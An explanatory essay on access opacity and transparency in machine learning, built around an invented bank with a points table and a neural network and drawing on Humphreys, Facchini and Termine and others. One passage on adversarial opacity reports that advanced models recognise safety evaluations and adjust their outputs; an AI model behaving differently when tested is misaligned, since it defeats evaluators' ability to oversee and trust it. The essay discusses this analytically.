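# Access opacity and transparency in machine learning, and how both depend on the user

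## Machine-learning systems and the first definition of opacity

In machine learning, developers supply examples and a procedure that extracts a rule from them, rather than writing the program's rule themselves. The rule may predict well even when the people who deal with it cannot say how it works. Philosophers and computer scientists call this condition opacity and its opposite transparency. One form, access opacity, is a limit on a user's ability to find the parts of a system that matter for explaining, predicting or controlling it, and to see what those parts do. The "user" may be a developer, an operator, an auditor, a scientist or someone affected by the system's output.

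Philosophers of science, writing about computer simulations, defined opacity relative to a particular person at a particular time. Much of the later technical literature instead treats it as a property that some kinds of program have and others lack.

### Building a supervised system

In supervised learning, every example comes with its correct answer. For example, a hypothetical bank wants a program to help it decide on personal loans. Its records of 20,000 past loans show five features of each borrower (yearly income, existing debt, years in the current job, missed payments in the past two years, and years as a customer) and whether the borrower repaid. The five features form the instance, x, and the outcome is the label, y. The 20,000 pairs are the training sample.

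*Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* (Facchini and Termine) distinguishes this sample from the training engine, the set of procedures by which the system learns, and from the learned model that results. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the steps in between for a neural network. The developers first fix an architecture. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by the weights on its incoming connections, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. The architecture therefore determines a family of functions f_w, one for each setting w of the weights. If the bank's network has two layers of 64 neurons between its five inputs and its single output, it has 5 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,480 weights, leaving aside some constant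 terms.

Training is a search for good values of those weights. A loss function L measures how far a prediction lies from the true label, for instance by the squared difference (y − f_w(x))². The average loss over the n examples in the sample is the empirical risk:

R(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The engine starts from some initial weights, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter R, and moves all of them a little in the direction that lowers it: w ← w − η∇R(w), where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. It repeats this many times, a procedure called gradient descent. The developers then try the trained network on a test set, which consists of loans they kept out of the sample. If it predicts badly, they change the settings and train again. The learned model is the network with its final weights. Nobody at the bank chose any of the 4,480 numbers, and none of them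 is labelled with what it stands for.

The same sample can also yield something much smaller. Suppose that the bank fits a points table as well:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Yearly income | +2 for each full €10,000 |
| Existing debt | −1 for each full €2,000 |
| Years in the current job | +1 for each year |
| Missed payments, past two years | −6 for each |
| Years as a customer | +1 for each year |

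The bank approves anyone with 12 points or more. An applicant who earns €40,000, owes €6,000, has been in the same job for seven years, missed one payment and joined the bank four years ago gets 8 − 3 + 7 − 6 + 4 = 10 points, so the bank refuses the application. Anyone with the table can check this by hand. The network takes the same five features and estimates the probability that the borrower will repay. When it uses the network, the bank approves anyone whose estimated probability is 0.9 or above.

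### Black boxes and models that are transparent by nature

Most researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable, would quickly classify the bank's two models as interpretable or as black boxes. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) use "black box" for a system that hides its internal logic from the user. They report that the field recognises a small set of interpretable models: decision trees, rules and linear models.

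A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as whether the debt exceeds €10,000, and each path through it ends in an answer. Each path can be read as an if-then rule, so a tree can be rewritten as a set of rules. A rule list puts such rules in order and applies the first one whose condition holds. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The sign of a weight shows whether the feature raises or lowers the score, and its size shows how strongly. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) classes scoring systems, or points tables, as a special group of linear models, and calls models of all these types "interpretable by nature".

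The most detailed version of the view comes from Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They call a model transparent if it is understandable by itself, and distinguish three levels of transparency. At the lowest, algorithmic transparency, the user can follow the process that leads from any input to its output, using mathematical tools if necessary. In a decomposable model, the user can also understand each input, parameter and calculation on its own. A person can think through a simulatable model as a whole and work it out by hand or in their head. Of the eleven model families they classify, linear and logistic regression, decision trees, rule learners and three others can reach all three levels and need no separate explanation technique. Tree ensembles (many trees whose answers the system pools), support vector machines and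 three kinds of neural network reach none. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark study, still groups its candidate models by these levels and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

Facchini and Termine call this the "received view". They say it treats opacity as an intrinsic property of a system, which follows from the system's complexity and its sub-symbolic character (its working parts do not correspond to concepts for which people have words). They reject the view, but its proponents already qualify it. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes the usual sorting of models as a convention, and notes that a neural network with no hidden layers might count as simple enough to simulate. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues concede that a tree stops being simulatable once it grows large, and that even logistic regression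 may need extra explanation when the audience is not expert. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* defines models that are interpretable "by nature" as those that their target group understands in their entirety. All of these definitions involve the user, although the table that sorts the models seldom shows this.

### Two definitions from the philosophy of simulation

In a 2004 book, the philosopher Paul Humphreys observed that most steps in many computer simulations are not open to "direct inspection and verification". *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) quotes this passage in tracing the idea of opacity from simulations to deep neural networks. After Humphreys's book appeared, Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys replied in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009)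 that they do raise new problems, because science now depends on calculations that no human can follow. In the same paper, he split his notion of opacity in two.

On the first definition, a process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, all the elements of the process that are epistemically relevant, that is, relevant to knowledge. On the second, it is *essentially* opaque to X if and only if X, given X's nature, could not know them all. Write E for the set of relevant elements of a process P:

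- P is opaque to X at t: there is some e in E that X does not know at t.
- P is essentially opaque to X: it is impossible, given the nature of X, that X knows every e in E.

A single gap in the user's knowledge is enough to meet the first definition of opacity. The second requires that the user be unable to know the whole set of elements, even if they could know any one of them. Humphreys remarked in a footnote that one could also define partial and full opacity, and left that to the reader.

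The definitions apply to processes. San Pedro concludes in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that only a process involving an equation or an algorithm can be opaque, not the equation or algorithm itself. The bank has at least two such processes, the training run and the scoring of an applicant, and the literature disagrees about whether the first is opaque. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), the opacity lies in the trained network, and how people train it is not mysterious, since students in a first course often write the central algorithm themselves. Stein and Raidl reply in effect that designers with full access to the training process may still not understand how the weights develop. Humphreys later extended his idea to machine learning and, according to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), counted both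 missing details of the updating algorithm and the representations inside the network among the things we do not know. Part of this dispute disappears once we distinguish the rule for updating weights, which fits on a line, from what thousands of applications of that rule did to these particular weights.

**Agent.** X is whoever is dealing with the process. Individual agents differ in what they already know and what they want from the process, and populations of agents differ in how much information, and what kind, they can handle. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif finds both kinds of dependence in the definition. X does not have to be human, since Humphreys had in mind a science in which machines might understand processes that people cannot.

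The first definition of opacity includes a time, t, because a process may be opaque to somebody in January and transparent to the same person in June, once they know more. The second definition, of essential opacity, omits t. San Pedro's explanation is that essential opacity depends on the agent's capacities, which he assumes do not change, whereas ordinary opacity depends on what the agent currently knows.

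If "impossible" meant logically impossible, the second definition would apply to almost nothing, because there is no contradiction in a person checking a billion steps. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) therefore takes it to mean what a human being cannot do with finite time, space and mental capacity. It also splits "know" into two conditions. The agent must have access to each step, and must be able to survey the steps, which means checking them all in finite time. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) also reads the impossibility as practical, but includes money and computing power among the limits. That seems too broad, because a budget is not part of anyone's nature, and a bank could then remove an essential opacity by buying a faster computer. The narrower reading, on which only the agent's own capacities count, fits the wording better.

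To score one applicant by hand with the invented network, a clerk would have to do 4,480 multiplications. At ten seconds each, that would take about twelve and a half hours, which is tedious but possible. If the training run went through the 20,000 loans a hundred times, the predictions alone required about nine billion multiplications, which would take the clerk more than 2,800 years. So if each multiplication is a relevant element, the training run is essentially opaque to the clerk, but the scoring of one applicant is not.

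Relevance is the hardest part of the definition to pin down. Humphreys says only that it depends on the kind of process, and gives the example of a mathematical proof, in which one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to keep. Durán and Formanek identify the relevant elements with the steps of a justification; somebody who already knows how a basic circuit adds two digits may skip its inner workings. *Solving the Black Box Problem* counts an element as relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the system's output. Such an element may be a physical structure, a mathematical fact or even a reason. These last two proposals differ in the case of the bank clerk who spent twelve and a half hours verifying that the score follows from the weights. He has his justification, but he may still have nothing to cite if the applicant asks why the bank refused her. Greif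 thinks that in many cases no universal standard of relevance exists. It is safer to tie relevance to a purpose, and to call an element relevant for a user who must know about it to explain, predict or control the system for the purpose at hand.

### Five elements and four users

For the bank's loan decisions, five elements are candidates for relevance.

| Element | Points table | Neural network |
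|---|---|---|
| Input format | Whole euros and whole years | Each feature rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 |
| List of features | The five features | The same five |
| How the features combine into a score | Addition of points | 4,480 weights in successive layers |
| Approval threshold | 12 points | 0.9 |
| Origin of the training data | 20,000 loans that the bank granted in earlier years | The same loans |

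The last row does not show that the training sample excludes everyone the bank turned away, because the bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to.

Four users deal with these decisions. The applicant, who was refused, wants to know what she could change before applying again. The loan officer enters her details, sees a score and has to tell her something about the decision. The bank's data scientist trained both models, has the weights and the sample, and must notice when predictions go wrong. An outside auditor, who knows statistics well, has a few weeks and whatever files the bank provides to find out whether it treats some group of applicants unfairly.

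On the common view, the points table is transparent and the network is a black box for all four. Under Humphreys's definition, we can't call either model opaque until we specify the agent, the time and the relevant elements. The two models differ most in how they combine the features, which is only one of the five rows. If the bank keeps its points table in a locked drawer and its data scientist has worked with the network for three years, which model is opaque may depend on the person.

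## What access opacity is and what causes it

Facchini and Termine take the notion of a relevant element from Humphreys but specify what a user has to know about it. In their 2022 definition, access opacity occurs when users have limited epistemic access to the elements that matter for explaining, predicting and controlling a system's behaviour. A user has epistemic access to an element if they can work out its location and functional role in the system's overall structure and functioning.

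A user may know an element's location but not its role, or the reverse. The data scientist can find in seconds the weight that connects the 32nd neuron of the first hidden layer in the bank's network to the 13th neuron of the second, but she can't tell from its position and value what it contributes to the bank's decisions. The refused applicant may know what an approval threshold does and assume that the bank uses one, but not know whether it comes before or after the loan officer's own judgment.

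"Functional role" could mean only the local arithmetic an element performs. In that case, the data scientist knows the role of every weight, since each one multiplies the value passed between two neurons. The term could also include what the element stands for. The reference to the system's overall functioning suggests a meaning between these two, which is the difference the element makes to what the system does. The meaning chosen affects how much of a network's opacity counts as access opacity.

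### Having the steps and being able to check them

Durán and Formanek set two conditions for knowing a computation, accessibility and surveyability, which divide the user's knowledge in another way. The user may lack access to the steps because the machine produces and discards them too fast, or because the user's memory is too small. Surveyability comes from the philosophy of mathematics, where it applies to proofs.

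Their wording causes a small logical problem. Let A mean that the user has access to all the steps, and S that the user can survey them all. Their argument implies that a process is opaque when either condition fails (¬A ∨ ¬S). But their final definition says that the user "doesn't have access to and can't survey" the steps, which reads most naturally as ¬A ∧ ¬S. On that reading, a complete printout of the bank's training run would end the opacity, even though nobody could check the printout in a lifetime. The "either" version is therefore better. Their definition of essential opacity avoids the problem because it says that the user cannot possibly both have access to the steps and survey them.

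"Access" is also weaker here than in Facchini and Termine's definition. For Durán and Formanek, a user who has the steps has access to them. The clerk who recalculated one applicant's score by hand met both of their conditions, perhaps without learning what most of the weights contribute. The data scientist can say exactly where the learning rate appears in the training program and what it does, although she has surveyed none of the nine billion multiplications. So neither account implies the other. Durán and Formanek want to know when somebody is justified in believing a computer's result, and checking matters for that. Locations and roles are more useful to someone who wants to explain or change the result.

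### Disclosure, skill and complexity

Facchini and Termine name three causes of access opacity: the designers' disclosure policy, the user's background knowledge and skills, and the system's complexity. They relate these to the three forms of opacity that Jenna Burrell distinguished in *How the machine thinks* (2016). Burrell's forms are intentional corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they become useful. She argued that people need to know which form they face before they can choose a remedy.

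Secrecy can make even a simple system opaque. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin on COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is simple enough to understand, according to its documentation, but its owner keeps it proprietary. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls this proprietary opacity and treats it as a policy choice, which lawmakers can reverse by requiring disclosure, giving auditors access or limiting trade secrets. Facchini and Termine also count privacy among designers' reasons for secrecy. This complicates the remedy, because a bank that published its loan records to make its model less opaque would reveal private information about its borrowers.

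The match is looser for knowledge and skills. What Burrell calls technical illiteracy is mainly the inability to code, as Larsson and colleagues (2022) observe in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*. Facchini and Termine include any background knowledge that helps, especially familiarity with the system. Suppose the bank resets "years as a customer" to zero whenever somebody closes an account and opens another. A loan officer who has never written code may know this, while a skilled programmer from outside the bank does not. On Facchini and Termine's wider account, the programmer is the one who lacks access to this element.

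Facchini and Termine divide complexity into size and format. Size is the number of elements and of relations between them, and format is the type of elements and the way they are related. A points table with 500 rows would be a hundred times the size of the bank's, but it would have the same format, and a clerk could still explain any row on its own. The network differs from the bank's table in both size and format. Yearly income affects the table's score by a single route, but there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 routes from income to the network's output, because income feeds all 64 neurons of the first hidden layer and each of those feeds all 64 neurons of the second. The network's format makes these routes harder to follow. An extra €10,000 of income adds two points for every applicant in the table, but its effect in the network depends on the applicant's other features, because each neuron mixes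 them and then applies a function whose graph is not a straight line.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes any system based on neural networks as opaque in practice and in principle. If complexity causes opacity, this claim is too broad. A network with the bank's five inputs and a single hidden neuron would have six weights, and a patient clerk could learn what each one does.

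Besides size and format, Burrell's third form covers a mismatch, quoted by Larsson and colleagues, between the mathematical procedures of machine learning and the ways people interpret meaning. Facchini and Termine assign part of this to complexity and part to what they call semantic opacity. They also complain that Burrell's scheme concentrates on the inner workings of systems and leaves out factors such as the quality and format of the data. The complaint about the data is reasonable, but the rest is unfair to Burrell, whose scheme also includes people's illiteracy and institutions' secrecy.

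Other authors have proposed longer lists. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, distinguish eight sources, grouped as architectural, analytical and socio-technical. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes adversarial opacity, which is harder to fit into the list of three. It reports that the most advanced models recognise safety evaluations with an accuracy approaching 80 per cent and adjust their outputs. An evaluator with the weights and the training logs may therefore still not know how a model will behave in ordinary use, even though nobody has hidden anything from them. We can still put the case under complexity, because the evaluator doesn't know which part of the model separates tests from real use, or how it works. But users who can't follow a complex model normally run it and watch what it does, and here that tells them less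 than usual.

### Opacity of the training sample

Facchini and Termine apply the definition separately to the training sample, the training engine and the learned model. They describe four circumstances in which a user has limited access to the sample.

In the simplest case, the developers withhold some or all of the data for commercial or ethical reasons. For example, the outside auditor may receive the bank's network and a summary of the 20,000 loans, but not the individual loan records.

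The data may also be too large or too varied to check. The bank's sample has six entries for each loan, or 120,000 in all. If the auditor needed one minute to compare each entry with the original paperwork, checking them all would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, and she has a few weeks. She could estimate the error rate from a random selection, which may be enough. Facchini and Termine have in mind much larger samples that combine several data formats, where it is hard even to know what kind of mistake to look for.

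A third difficulty arises when a system learns in an open environment, such as the web or the streets around a self-driving car. Facchini and Termine's example is Google's Quick, Draw!, a game in which a program guesses what players are drawing. They think it is practically impossible to find out afterwards which data influenced such a system, and warn that it may pick up biases nobody can detect. If the bank let its network adjust itself after every loan, the model could also change after the loan officer had got used to it, a problem other authors call update opacity.

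The three causes do not explain opacity in open environments well. There, the developers lack a record of what the system took in. They need not be hiding anything, and more expertise would not help them. If they had stored every input, they would have an ordinary large sample, which is hard to check but not impossible to reconstruct. Poor record-keeping should therefore count as a cause too, and "practically impossible" is too strong for systems whose developers can log the inputs. It is more plausible for a robot whose sensors produce more data than anyone stores.

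Finally, developers may transform the data so much that the user no longer recognises them. Neural networks usually cannot learn from raw data, so developers first map the data into a feature space, where numbers represent each case in a form the network can use. According to Facchini and Termine, the result is often incomprehensible, and there is usually no way to recover the raw data from it.

Understanding a transformed feature and recovering the original data from it are separate problems. Suppose a bank rescales each feature to lie between 0 and 1. If incomes in the sample run from zero to €200,000, an income of €40,000 becomes 0.2. A loan officer cannot interpret 0.2, but anyone who knows the range can undo the calculation. Suppose instead that the bank replaces income and debt with the ratio of debt to income. An applicant who owes €6,000 and earns €40,000 has a ratio of 0.15, and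 so does one who owes €12,000 and earns €80,000. Every loan officer understands this ratio, but nobody can recover the original figures from it.

The worst cases are both unreadable and irreversible. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, by the philosopher Emanuele Ratti, describes one in psychiatry. Traditionally, a psychiatrist helps choose features that matter in the field, such as cortical thickness, and developers calculate them from brain images. Many systems now construct their own features by passing a small grid of learned weights over the image and calculating a weighted sum for each region. They use the resulting numbers, called embeddings, for prediction. A psychiatrist can follow how someone measured cortical thickness and object if the method was poor, but it is hard to tell how embeddings came about or whether they reflect anything psychiatrists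 consider relevant.

### Five levels for the training engine and the learned model

The training engine and the learned model are computational artefacts, things people build to compute. Philosophers of computing describe such artefacts at several levels of abstraction, each covering the entities and activities that matter at a particular level of detail. Facchini and Termine take five levels from Fresco and Primiero's *Miscomputation*, which used them to classify errors in computing systems.

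Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, work through a similar series for a program that calculates factorials. The specification is to obtain the factorial of an integer, and the function maps integers to integers. The algorithm returns 1 if the input is 0, and otherwise multiplies the input by the factorial of the next lower integer. A few lines of C code express the algorithm, and a computer with enough memory runs them. A fault at one level can leave the levels above it intact. If the algorithm adds where it should multiply, the specification is still correct, but the program returns 16 instead of 120 for the factorial of 5.

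The same program shows that access at one level does not guarantee access at another. It stores its result as a "long" integer, which on many computers cannot exceed about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. The factorial of 20, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, fits within this limit, but the factorial of 21, about 5.1 × 10¹⁹, exceeds it. A user who knows the algorithm but not the code will therefore predict the output correctly up to 20 and wrongly at 21. The relevant element for that last prediction is the storage limit, which is part of the implementation.

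For the bank's network, the five levels look like this:

| Level | Training engine | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Functional specification: what it computes | From 20,000 labelled loans to weights with a low average error | From five features to a probability of repayment |
| Design specification: the procedure, as a series of states | Each state is a full set of weights, and each update leads to the next | Five inputs lead to 64 values, then another 64, then one |
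| Algorithm design: the rules for carrying out the procedure | w ← w − η∇R(w) | Multiply by the weights, add up, apply the fixed function |
| Algorithm implementation: the program | The training script, with its settings | The scoring program and the file of weights |
| Algorithm execution: the physical run | One night's run on the bank's hardware | The calculation of one applicant's score on a server |

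Facchini and Termine give the example of a molecular biologist who may need only the functional specification of a program that predicts cancer, while a computer scientist checking the program's reliability may have to examine it down to the hardware. Their list of levels extends an earlier one by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who distinguished the algorithm, the code and the run.

They conclude that people consider an artefact opaque if they have limited access to the levels that suit their background knowledge and are relevant to their purposes. A level can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. The applicant wants to know how her missed payment affected her result. The relevant level is the algorithm, but it does not suit her background because she cannot read the mathematics. No level meets both conditions, so the definition doesn't settle whether the artefact is opaque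 to her, even though her lack of knowledge is plainly causing opacity. The definition works better if relevance alone determines the level, and a poor fit with the user's background counts as one reason why access fails.

Stein and Raidl deny that the opacity of the training engine, which they call learning opacity, is just a matter of limited access, since it affects even the designers. On this point they differ from Facchini and Termine only in vocabulary. The designers Stein and Raidl describe have every weight at every step, which is access in Durán and Formanek's sense, but they cannot say what role the updates played in producing the final network.

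Stein and Raidl add to Facchini and Termine's account of complexity, which concerns the size and format of a static structure, by tracing learning opacity to the way training unfolds over time. Small differences in the initial weights may grow into large ones, much as a ball on the ridge of a roof may roll down either side. Training also involves feedback, because each update changes the weights from which the engine calculates the next update, and its course depends on the particular sample. Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible, because a training method without these properties would learn in a fundamentally different way.

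### Link opacity and semantic opacity

The data scientist can fill in every cell of the table for the learned model without knowing what any neuron represents or why some people fail to repay their loans. Facchini and Termine treat these gaps in knowledge as separate kinds of opacity.

In *Towards a Taxonomy of Pragmatic Opacity* (July 2021), they distinguished structural, link and informational opacity. In *A First Contextual Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* (December 2021), they renamed structural opacity "access opacity" and informational opacity "semantic opacity", and they kept these terms in the 2022 version. "Access" suits their view better than "structural" because it implies somebody who has or lacks access, while "structural" suggests a feature of the system. The new term also avoids confusion with Creel, who uses "structural" for the level of the code.

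Link opacity occurs when scientists study a real-world phenomenon using a model but get too little information from the model to explain, predict or control that phenomenon. Facchini and Termine divide link opacity by whether the missing information concerns causes, mechanisms or laws.

The bank's points table shows how lacking access to a model differs from lacking information about causes. The refused applicant had 10 points and needed 12. If nothing else changes, she will gain one point for another year in her job and one for another year as a customer, so the bank will accept her in a year. Anyone with the table can work this out, but they can't tell from it whether another year with the bank would make her more likely to repay. Perhaps reliable people stay with one bank, but staying doesn't make anyone more reliable.

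Facchini and Termine explain the difference using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three layers of causal questions: what follows if I see x, what follows if I do x, and what would have followed if I had done x. Observational data are enough for the first layer, but the other two need assumptions about causes that go beyond the data. In 2022 they argued that machine-learning systems usually work at the first layer because they cannot form hypotheses. That is a fair description of a network fitted to loan records, but the argument doesn't apply to a system that proposes hypotheses or designs experiments.

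To describe a mechanism, scientists need to know which parts and activities produce the phenomenon. As for laws, a system with enough measurements could find Charles's law, which relates the volume of a gas to its temperature, because both quantities are observable. But Gauss's law relates electric charge to the electric field, which nobody observes directly. Facchini and Termine say that postulating such an entity took theoretical work.

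Semantic opacity occurs when the format in which a system stores or manipulates information prevents the user from interpreting it. The model may have no clear interpretation, one that the user lacks the knowledge to grasp, or one that is unsuitable for the context. Facchini and Termine call this content opacity when the problem lies in the stored information, and inferential opacity when it lies in the steps by which the system draws conclusions. The terms in a rule such as "if missed payments exceed two, refuse" refer to things in the world, whereas a weight of 0.37 is only the value that helped to make the prediction error small. Ratti reports a similar idea in Humphreys's late work, called representational opacity. Humphreys described the representations in deep networks as distributed, and as implicit in that we need further inferences to find out what they refer to.

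### Does each kind occur without the others?

Facchini and Termine claim that the three kinds are logically independent, meaning that none can be defined in terms of another and none is necessary or sufficient for another. To test the second part, we need only three cases, each with a different kind occurring without the other two.

Facchini and Termine illustrate link opacity with a molecular biologist who uses a decision tree to predict a disease from genetic mutations. She can follow every branch and knows the mutation named in each test, but she learns nothing about how the mutations cause the disease. They say that she would probably find the tree as opaque as a deep network. That is true only of link opacity, because she has far better access to the tree.

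The applicant whose bank keeps its points table in a locked drawer faces access opacity. The table's entries have clear meanings, and she could read their format. She isn't studying loan defaults, so link opacity doesn't arise. It would arise for an economist who hoped to learn about defaults from the hidden table. A simulation of planetary orbits is a stronger example, although it involves no machine learning. Astronomers know the laws they programmed into it, and every number stands for a position, a speed or a mass. Yet if a simulated asteroid leaves its orbit after three million years, they may be unable to find which of the billions of steps mattered.

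Models based on known physics can have link opacity as well as access opacity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* examines simulations of hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. The simulations use established physics, but the paper classes them as opaque because modellers do not fully understand which features of the simulations explain their successes and failures. This is partly a question of how the simulations relate to the real plasma, so it involves link opacity too.

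Semantic opacity is the hardest kind to find without the others. Suppose that a physicist trains a network with two hidden neurons to predict the volume of a gas from its temperature at constant pressure. She plots its predictions, which form a straight line, and infers Charles's law. If she only wanted a regularity of this kind, there is no link opacity. The network has four weights, and she can say how changing any of them would alter the line, so she has epistemic access to them. But the values of the two hidden neurons don't correspond to any physical quantity.

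This case depends on what "functional role" means. If knowing a neuron's role included knowing what it stands for, the physicist would lack access, and semantic opacity would always involve access opacity. If the role were only local arithmetic, the data scientist would have access to all 4,480 weights of the bank's network, and most of what people call its black-box character would be semantic opacity. To keep the two kinds of opacity separate and still have access opacity cover large networks, an element's role must be its contribution to the system's behaviour.

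Facchini and Termine describe how one kind of opacity can lead to another. Limited access to a model may cause both of the other kinds, and semantic opacity causes link opacity whenever the user cannot interpret the levels that are relevant for understanding the phenomenon. This is consistent with their claim that semantic opacity is not sufficient for link opacity, because the levels a user cannot interpret may not be relevant. The physicist could not interpret her network's hidden layer, but she did not need it to find the law. If she had wanted to learn from the hidden neurons why gases expand, their lack of meaning would have caused link opacity too.

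## In what sense transparency is the dual of access opacity

Facchini and Termine define access opacity as "limited" access to the relevant elements of a system. This covers both the applicant whose bank keeps its points table in a locked drawer and an auditor who knows everything she needs except one setting. To define the opposite of access opacity, we first have to decide how much a user can be missing before the system counts as opaque to her.

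### Four statements about access

Take one user at one time, with one purpose, and let E be the set of elements that are relevant for her. Write A(e) if she has epistemic access to the element e. With the symbols ∀ ("for every"), ∃ ("for at least one") and ¬ ("not"), we can make four statements about her:

| Name | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Full transparency | ∀e A(e) | She has access to every relevant element |
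| Full opacity | ∀e ¬A(e) | She has access to no relevant element |
| Partial transparency | ∃e A(e) | She has access to at least one |
| Opacity, as Humphreys defines it | ∃e ¬A(e) | She lacks access to at least one |

Full transparency and Humphreys's opacity are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true of any user. She either has access to every element or lacks access to at least one. Full opacity and partial transparency are contradictories for the same reason.

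Full transparency and full opacity are contraries, so they cannot both be true of the same user, but both are false of anyone who has access to some elements and not to others. A system that isn't fully transparent is therefore not necessarily fully opaque, though the phrase "black box" makes it easy to think so. Partial transparency and Humphreys's opacity can both be true of the same user, and at least one of them must be.

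These relations assume that E has at least one member. If a user needed to know nothing about the system, both "every" statements would be true for lack of a counterexample, and the system would be both fully transparent and fully opaque to her.

Access requires knowing both where an element is and what it does, so full opacity need not be total ignorance. A technician who moves the network's files between servers may be able to locate every element without knowing what any of them does. He has access to none of them, so the network is fully opaque to him, although he knows more about it than somebody who has never seen the files. We could reserve "full opacity" for users who know neither the location nor the role of any element. But a person could then lack access to every relevant element without facing full opacity, so keeping the current definition is simpler.

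### What "dual" means here

Logicians form the dual of an operator by negating it on both sides. The dual of "every" is "at least one", because "not every element is such that she lacks it" means that there is one she has. We can put the negation in three places in the formula for full transparency:

- Outside only: ¬∀e A(e), which is the same as ∃e ¬A(e), Humphreys's opacity.
- Inside only: ∀e ¬A(e), full opacity.
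- On both sides: ¬∀e ¬A(e), which is the same as ∃e A(e), partial transparency.

The strict dual of full transparency is thus a weaker kind of transparency, not a kind of opacity. Transparency can be called the dual of access opacity only in the sense of a matched opposite, where the user, the elements and the notion of access stay the same and "has" replaces "lacks". "Dual" does not seem to be an established name for this pair. The pairing is a reconstruction from Facchini and Termine's definition, and it is useful mainly because it keeps E the same on both sides. Otherwise, a customer who complains that a system is opaque and a company that calls it transparent may be talking about different elements.

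Humphreys did not define opacity as the negation of transparency. According to Greif, he understood transparency in 2004 as analytic tractability, which requires that an agent be able to break up the process between a model's inputs and outputs into modular steps, each methodologically acceptable both alone and together with the others. Under his 2009 definition, a process is opaque to an agent who doesn't know all of its relevant elements. In the bank's points table, an income of €19,999 earns no more points than one of €10,000. If a statistician who knows every row finds that rounding indefensible, the scoring process isn't analytically tractable for her, but it isn't opaque to her either, because she knows all of its elements. A clerk who could work through the table but hasn't yet looked at it has the ability that transparency requires but doesn't know the elements, so the process is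 both transparent and opaque to him.

### Three elements out of five

The bank's loan officer has to explain the neural network's decisions to applicants and notice when a score looks wrong. Suppose all five elements in the earlier table are relevant to this. She types in the five features, so she knows what they are. Her manager has told her the bank approves anyone who scores 0.9 or above. She worked at the bank when it granted the 20,000 loans, and she knows they became the training sample. But she doesn't know that the program rescales each feature or what the 4,480 weights do.

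The network is therefore opaque to her in Humphreys's sense, because she lacks two elements. It isn't fully opaque, because she has three. Both extremes fail. If she could know any of the five elements without the others, there would be 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of access, of which one is full transparency, one is full opacity and 30 lie in between. (That is a count of possibilities, which says nothing about how often each one occurs.)

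*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* adopts Kempt's definition of opacity as "the degree of unknown elements in a machine". If the degree is simply the proportion of elements that a user doesn't know, it depends on how we divide up the system. The officer knows three of the network's five elements, which would make it three fifths transparent to her. But if we count each of the five features as a separate element, the same knowledge gives her seven elements out of nine, or 78 per cent. If instead we count each weight separately, she knows three out of 4,484, which is less than a tenth of one per cent.

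The elements also differ in importance. When a refused applicant asks what to change, the officer can name the features and say how far the score fell short of 0.9, but not which change would close the gap. Learning about the rescaling would raise her count to four fifths but wouldn't help her answer the applicant.

Giving each element a fixed weight for importance doesn't fix the measure either, because some elements are useful only together. With the points table but no threshold, the officer can work out that the applicant has 10 points, but not whether that is enough. With the threshold alone, she knows that an applicant needs 12 points but can't calculate how many this one has. With both, she can predict the refusal with certainty.

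We can still say that the network has become more transparent to the officer if she keeps everything she knows and gains access to one more relevant element. But suppose the bank can send her on either of two courses, one about the rescaling and one about how the features combine. Each would make the network more transparent to her than it is now, but we can't say which would do more without considering what she wants to do with the knowledge. San Pedro argues that epistemic opacity comes in degrees. We can accept this without supposing that any two degrees can be compared, or that counting elements measures them.

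### Transparency "to the extent that"

*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen 2022) defines opacity and transparency as matters of degree. A system is transparent to a person to the extent that the person is in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes, and opaque to the extent that the person is not. On Vaassen's broadly interventionist account, a factor causally explains an outcome if changing that factor, while leaving the other causes alone, is accompanied by a change in the outcome or its probability. Roughly, a person grasps the explanation if they know the cause and understand how changes in it affect the outcome.

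In the bank's points table, the applicant's missed payment explains the refusal in this sense, because without it she would have had 16 points instead of 10 and the bank would have approved the loan. Her income also explains the refusal, since another €10,000 would have brought her to 12 points, which would also have been enough for approval. An applicant who knows about the missed payment but not about the income grasps only one of these explanations. For her, the table is both transparent and opaque to some extent, just as partial transparency and Humphreys's opacity can both be true of one user.

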